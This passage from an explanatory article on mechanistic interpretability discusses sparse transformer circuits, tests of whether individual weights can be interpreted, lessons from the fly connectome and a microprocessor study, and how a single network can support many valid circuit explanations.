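Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a value and averages those values over all the preceding tokens. If the value is 1, a list inside another list has an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens, because it has two opening brackets, while a simple list has an average of 0.1. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list has fallen to 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple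 ones, and it did. This correct prediction is strong evidence for their explanation, because they had not used those inputs to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Data still guided the search for both circuits, and the researchers asked whether they could have found them from the weights alone. They think they could have found the quotation circuit, because its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217, so they doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

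The circuits may also be less complete than they look. Gao and colleagues showed that each circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is held at its average, and that removing the circuit badly damages performance. But the princess example shows that a small circuit can pass one test of sufficiency and fail when the rest of the network varies. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the sparse training and found that the resulting circuits could misrepresent the model's computation.

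Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce models that match the best dense ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with connections that translate activity between the two. In an early test, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model more likely to choose the other mark.

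### Testing individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time from a model's MLP layers and found the places in a text where its predictions changed most. A language model wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether most of the damage disappeared. They also tried restoring it only where the rule did not apply, which should have made little difference if the rule was right. They did not count rules that applied to more than half of the text.

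The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The test on new text, in the last column, is the strictest because the rule had to work reliably across ten separate samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
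| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they provide the fairest comparison. The share of nonzero weights that pass the strictest test is about six times as large in the sparse model, although it has far fewer nonzero weights. Some of that gap may be due to measurement, since removing a single weight from a dense model often has too small an effect to measure reliably. The first column alone could easily mislead a researcher. In Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, 12% of weights seemed to have a clear role in the text used to write the rules, but almost none of those rules held up reliably on new text.

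Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed the strictest test. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

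## Which lessons of the fly connectome carry over to artificial networks

Even in sparse networks, researchers cannot yet explain most of the individual weights. The fly connectome is an imperfect guide to whether they ever will, because its unknowns are different from those in an artificial network. This difference weakens two inferences from the fly. One is that a complete table of weights may be uninformative, because a nearly complete wiring diagram left the fly's circuits ambiguous. The other is that networks with sparse connections and known cell types should be easier to understand, because these features made fly neurons predictable.

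### How researchers compare the two

Researchers have compared artificial networks to brains since the field of mechanistic interpretability began. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the field's name for a series of posts that began in 2020. The first post's goal was to "understand the *mechanistic* implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that leading figures have called the field "neuroscience of artificial neural networks".

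Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's, such as being able to record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he likes. Notes on the essay, also titled *Interpretability Vs Neuroscience*, give another advantage as "Not Only Do You Have the Connectome, You Have the Weights!"

Some researchers use "connectome" more loosely. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, apply it to networks of features that tend to be active together, which they computed from a million tokens of text. These networks summarize activity, so they are closer to the correlations that Randi and colleagues measured in roundworms than to a wiring diagram.

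Several of the best-known arguments use artificial networks to draw conclusions about brains. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reason that if nobody can explain a trained network whose weights are all known, then knowing the strength of every connection in a brain may not be enough to explain it either. They do not make the pessimistic argument about weights that uses the fly to draw conclusions about artificial networks.

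### The pessimistic argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Weights are to an artificial network what a connectome is to a brain.
2. The fly's connectome did not determine what its circuits do.
3. Therefore an artificial network's weights will not reveal what the network does.

The fly models support the second premise, since even wiring, signs and a task together did not determine T4c's preferred direction. The first premise is weak. The table compares a connectome with an artificial network's weights and architecture. The architecture specifies how the units are arranged and what each one computes.

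| Property | Fly connectome | Weights and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Yes, apart from some small connections | Yes |
| Strength of each connection | Synapse count only | Exact |
| Sign of each connection | Inferred from other evidence | Exact |
| How a unit turns input into output | No | Exact |
| Resting level | No | Exact (the bias) |
| Timing | No | Fixed by the design |
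| Signals that bypass the connections | Mostly missing | None |

A computer can calculate an artificial network's output for any input from its weights and architecture, but nobody can do the same for a brain from its connectome alone. The ambiguity in the fly came from physical properties that nobody had measured. Artificial networks have no such properties, so this kind of underdetermination does not carry over. Olah's remark about having the weights implies the same about brains in general, and the fly models are a concrete example.

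The facts shared by all 50 Flyvis models don't determine which direction of motion T4c cells prefer. But each trained model also has its own parameter values, and a computer can use them to calculate the direction its T4c cells prefer. A trained Flyvis model is itself an artificial network, and all its responses can be calculated this way.

Neuroscientists would need a great deal of data to reach the point where interpretability researchers start. In *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld tried to reach it for a simulated fly. They reduced a trained Flyvis model to 217 columns, with 13,741 neurons and 434,122 connections, and recorded every neuron's activity in response to visual input. They then trained a second network to predict that activity from the recordings, the visual input and a list of which neurons connect.

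When the simulated neurons were very noisy, the second network recovered the connection strengths almost perfectly (an R² of 0.99), along with the time constants and resting potentials. Noise probably helps by making neurons that usually rise and fall together vary separately, which lets training distinguish their effects. The result depends on recordings of every neuron's voltage, which nobody can yet make in a living fly. Allier and colleagues also warn that many combinations of parameters can produce indistinguishable predictions. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can read an artificial network's parameters directly from a file.

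Even exact weights do not fully determine how an AI product behaves. A language model's weights set the probability of each possible next token, but the surrounding software often picks among the tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts. The weights also do not include the prompt, or the search tools and other programs that a company connects to the model.

### Knowing every weight without understanding the network

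As with the fly, it may be hard to find a description of an artificial network that is both short and true. Some of the earliest artificial networks did not have this problem. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, people often designed them by hand, so the relation between weights and abilities was clear. In trained networks, that relation is no longer clear.

Lillicrap and Kording pointed out in 2019 that a programmer can define an object-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, but training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect every weight and calculate the activity of every unit, yet the two knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

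They attribute this to compressibility, meaning how far a description can shrink before it stops working. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out many that matter. A network that recognizes objects has to store many particular facts about the world, and it may be impossible to summarize them without losing some. In experiments, networks trained to recognize everyday objects could not easily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far too many for a person to read.

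Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand artificial networks best through their architecture, training objective and learning rule, and that neuroscientists should study how brains develop and learn. Their argument is strongest against attempts to explain a whole network. A narrower question may have a short answer even if the whole network has no short explanation, as with Gao and colleagues' nine-connection circuit for quotation marks.

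In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that researchers who know what individual neurons do can "read algorithms off of the weights", and that they understand some parts well enough to write the weights by hand. This is a demanding test, because a working replacement shows that the explanation left out nothing essential to that part's job. But his claim covers only parts of networks. The millions of virtual weights that Turner and colleagues needed for a tiny language model seem much closer in complexity to Go than to tic-tac-toe.

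*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) isolates the problem of inferring function from wiring by giving a language model another network's weights as text without letting it run that network. The preprint compares this to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Most interpretability researchers allow themselves to do both.

### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

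An engineer might expect a complete diagram to be enough to understand a system. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a thought experiment by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about understanding a radio. An engineer comes to understand the radio by tracing its parts and drawing the circuit, while a biologist removes one part from each of a hundred radios and records the noises they make.

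Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and Commodore 64 era. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which Jonas and Kording call "a full connectome". Because engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves, the team could also simulate the chip accurately enough to start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete diagram and exact rules for every part, as an interpretability researcher does.

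They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. In one test, they forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame. Forcing the transistor on made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560, while 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform general operations, such as adding numbers, that different games use in different ways, so the test does not show that any of them is specialized for a game such as *Donkey Kong*.

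Another method sorted transistors into types by their connections, as anatomists do with neurons. It found real patterns, including a group of transistors that store the chip's state, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Other methods found signals that track the chip's clock and whether it is reading or writing memory. None of these methods recovered the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and operates on numbers in small stores called registers.

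Tyler Benster calls the study controversial. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that an engineer can describe a chip one module at a time and combine the descriptions using the wiring diagram, but nobody knows whether a brain has such a hierarchy. If it doesn't, neuroscience shouldn't be judged by whether it can explain a brain the way an engineer explains a chip. The same objection applies to artificial networks, because training sets their weights without any plan for modules.

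Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain in many ways, that they simulated only the start of each game, and that they used the methods naively. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in the understanding that current techniques produce. The study does not show that wiring diagrams are useless, since the simulation required one. Engineers understand the chip, so an explanation exists that the methods failed to find.

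The chip also resembles the fly in a way that Jonas and Kording do not discuss. The same wiring runs all three games, because the program is stored in memory. Someone who studied only the transistors could learn how the chip adds numbers but not which game it will play. Similarly, a language model's weights determine its response to every prompt but do not show which prompts people will write.

Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have told them more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known that chips contain them. Activation patching follows the first suggestion. It compares two inputs that differ in one detail, which isolates a single step of a computation, while starting a whole video game does not.

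### The optimistic argument

The optimistic argument is that the success of Flyvis suggests artificial networks with sparse connections and recognizable types of unit should be easier to understand. Fly neurons connect to relatively few others, and anatomists have sorted them into types. With only 734 free parameters in its circuit, Flyvis predicted the responses of many of these cells. Lappalainen and colleagues claim only that sparse connections make it easier to predict activity in biological circuits, so the conclusion about artificial networks goes beyond their claim.

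Machine Learning for Science (2024), a blog, contrasts the fly model's 735 parameters (one more than the paper's count) with the billions in most artificial networks. This makes the model look simpler than it is, because the comparison leaves out the synapse counts and the decoder's parameters.

A more serious objection is that sparse wiring helped because modellers did not know the connection strengths, and fewer connections meant fewer strengths to estimate. In the digit-recognizing networks, predictions no longer depended on sparsity once the modellers trained with rough estimates of the strengths. Researchers already know an artificial network's strengths exactly and can run it to get its activity, so they don't need sparsity to estimate either.

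Cell types helped the fly model for a similar reason. Neurons of one type share physical properties, so the model had fewer parameters to fit. Convolutional networks also share weights across an image, and transformers share them across tokens, but neither is easy to interpret.

Sparsity may still help in another way, by leaving a person fewer routes to trace. The smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found support this, although most individual weights in such models remain unexplained. This evidence comes from artificial networks and does not depend on the fly connectome.

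Named types also help human readers, because a name like Mi1 connects a neuron to years of research on its anatomy and physiology. A unit in a newly trained network has no such history, so researchers usually have to label it based on the inputs that activate it.

*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points to other features that may make brains easier to understand. Spreading a computation across the brain uses energy, which favours keeping each computation in one place, and brain regions specialize to some extent. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that strong modularity, nearly linear responses or high noise could make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. Engineers could build some of these pressures into training. The fly models cannot show whether doing so would make artificial networks easier to understand, because nobody has compared the models with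 a fly that lacks these features.

### Knowing the task and the likely inputs

A narrower lesson does carry over. It helps to know what a system is for and what inputs it usually receives. Flyvis, for example, needed training on a motion task before its T4 and T5 cells became direction-selective. In the microprocessor study, knowing that the chip contains adders would have shown the researchers what to look for. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could have traced their bracket-closing circuit without examples of the task.

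The task supplied missing physical values in Flyvis, but an artificial network's values are already known, so there the task narrows the search for an explanation.

Relying on the task to interpret weights also has a drawback. Reading weights is attractive because it could reveal how a network behaves in untested cases, but a search guided by the usual inputs may miss those cases. The training objective of a language model is too general to help much, because knowing that the model learned to predict the next token does not show what any particular weight contributes. Researchers therefore choose small tasks, such as closing a quotation, and their explanations may hold only for those tasks.

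### Fair controls

Fly modellers also learned that testing a claim about structure requires a fair comparison. An altered wiring can look worse only because it uses parameters trained for the original, as happened with Liu's mirrored connectome.

The same mistake is possible with artificial networks. Suppose a researcher shuffles the connections in one layer of a trained network and its accuracy collapses. The other layers had adapted to the original arrangement, so the collapse shows only that the trained parts fit together. To test whether the original arrangement was better than the shuffled one, the researcher would have to train the shuffled design from scratch, as with the fly wirings.

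The Transmitter describes a "digital sphinx", a model with a worm's brain and a fly's body, to illustrate the pitfalls of using deep learning to model biology. If training can make this mismatched animal move, good movement is weak evidence that a model has the right brain.

Jonas and Kording propose another kind of control, trying a method on a system whose workings are already known. Five of the transistors they examined responded much more strongly to some brightnesses of the last pixel drawn than to others, although none of the five was directly involved in setting that brightness. A neuroscientist who found neurons that responded this way might have called them brightness detectors.

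Retraining the largest AI models for each comparison would be too expensive, but many claims can be tested without it. For example, to check whether a network is less accurate without a particular connection, researchers can remove the connection and measure the accuracy. Interpretability researchers can run experiments more easily than fly modellers, who would struggle to raise a fly with shuffled wiring and see what it learns.

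### Several solutions and several explanations

The 50 Flyvis models also show that training can produce several solutions to the same task. *FlyHack* concludes that a claim drawn from one trained model applies to "one member of an ensemble of trained solutions". The same limit applies to any claim about how networks in general do something, such as how transformers match brackets. It matters less for understanding one particular released model, because its weights are fixed and the alternatives are not in use.

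But even a single network with known weights can have several explanations. Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has three hidden units, P, Q and R, and its output is 0.5P − 1.5Q − 0.5R + 0.5, with anything above 0.75 counted as 1.

| Inputs | P | Q | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

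Describing each unit as a yes-or-no signal requires choosing a cutoff for P. With a cutoff of 0.5, P means "at least one input is 1", and the network computes "at least one, but not both". With a cutoff of 1.5, P means "both inputs are 1", the same as Q, and the network uses Q and R to compute "not both, and not neither". Both explanations fit every row of the table. More than one circuit is also sufficient, because without R the outputs are 0.5, 1 and 0, which the threshold still classifies correctly.

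Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR and listed all its possible circuits. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations per circuit as a sequence of logic gates. Counting each pairing of a circuit with an interpretation as a separate explanation, the network has about 45,500 explanations.

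Interventions can rule out some explanations. If a researcher sets P to 0 when one input is 1, the output falls to 0.5 and the network gives the wrong answer. The output would not change if the network relied only on Q and R, so that explanation fails. Méloux and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter approach. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose activity represented each algorithm's intermediate steps, so that changing the units always had the same effect as changing the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

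When the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network found to have an interpreted circuit had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, which fits the idea that more demanding tasks leave fewer solutions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

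This ambiguity comes from summarizing the XOR network's exact arithmetic as a few logical steps, whereas T4c's preferred direction was ambiguous because the connectome lacked the facts that would settle it. A researcher can always use the full arithmetic instead, but for a large network that explanation would no longer be short.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control what a network does. For those who want a single answer, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any part out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They acknowledge that their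 networks were tiny and that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Explanations that give the same results on every tested input can still differ on new ones, so the most useful test is a prediction that could turn out to be false. Gao and colleagues' bracket-closing circuit passed such a test.
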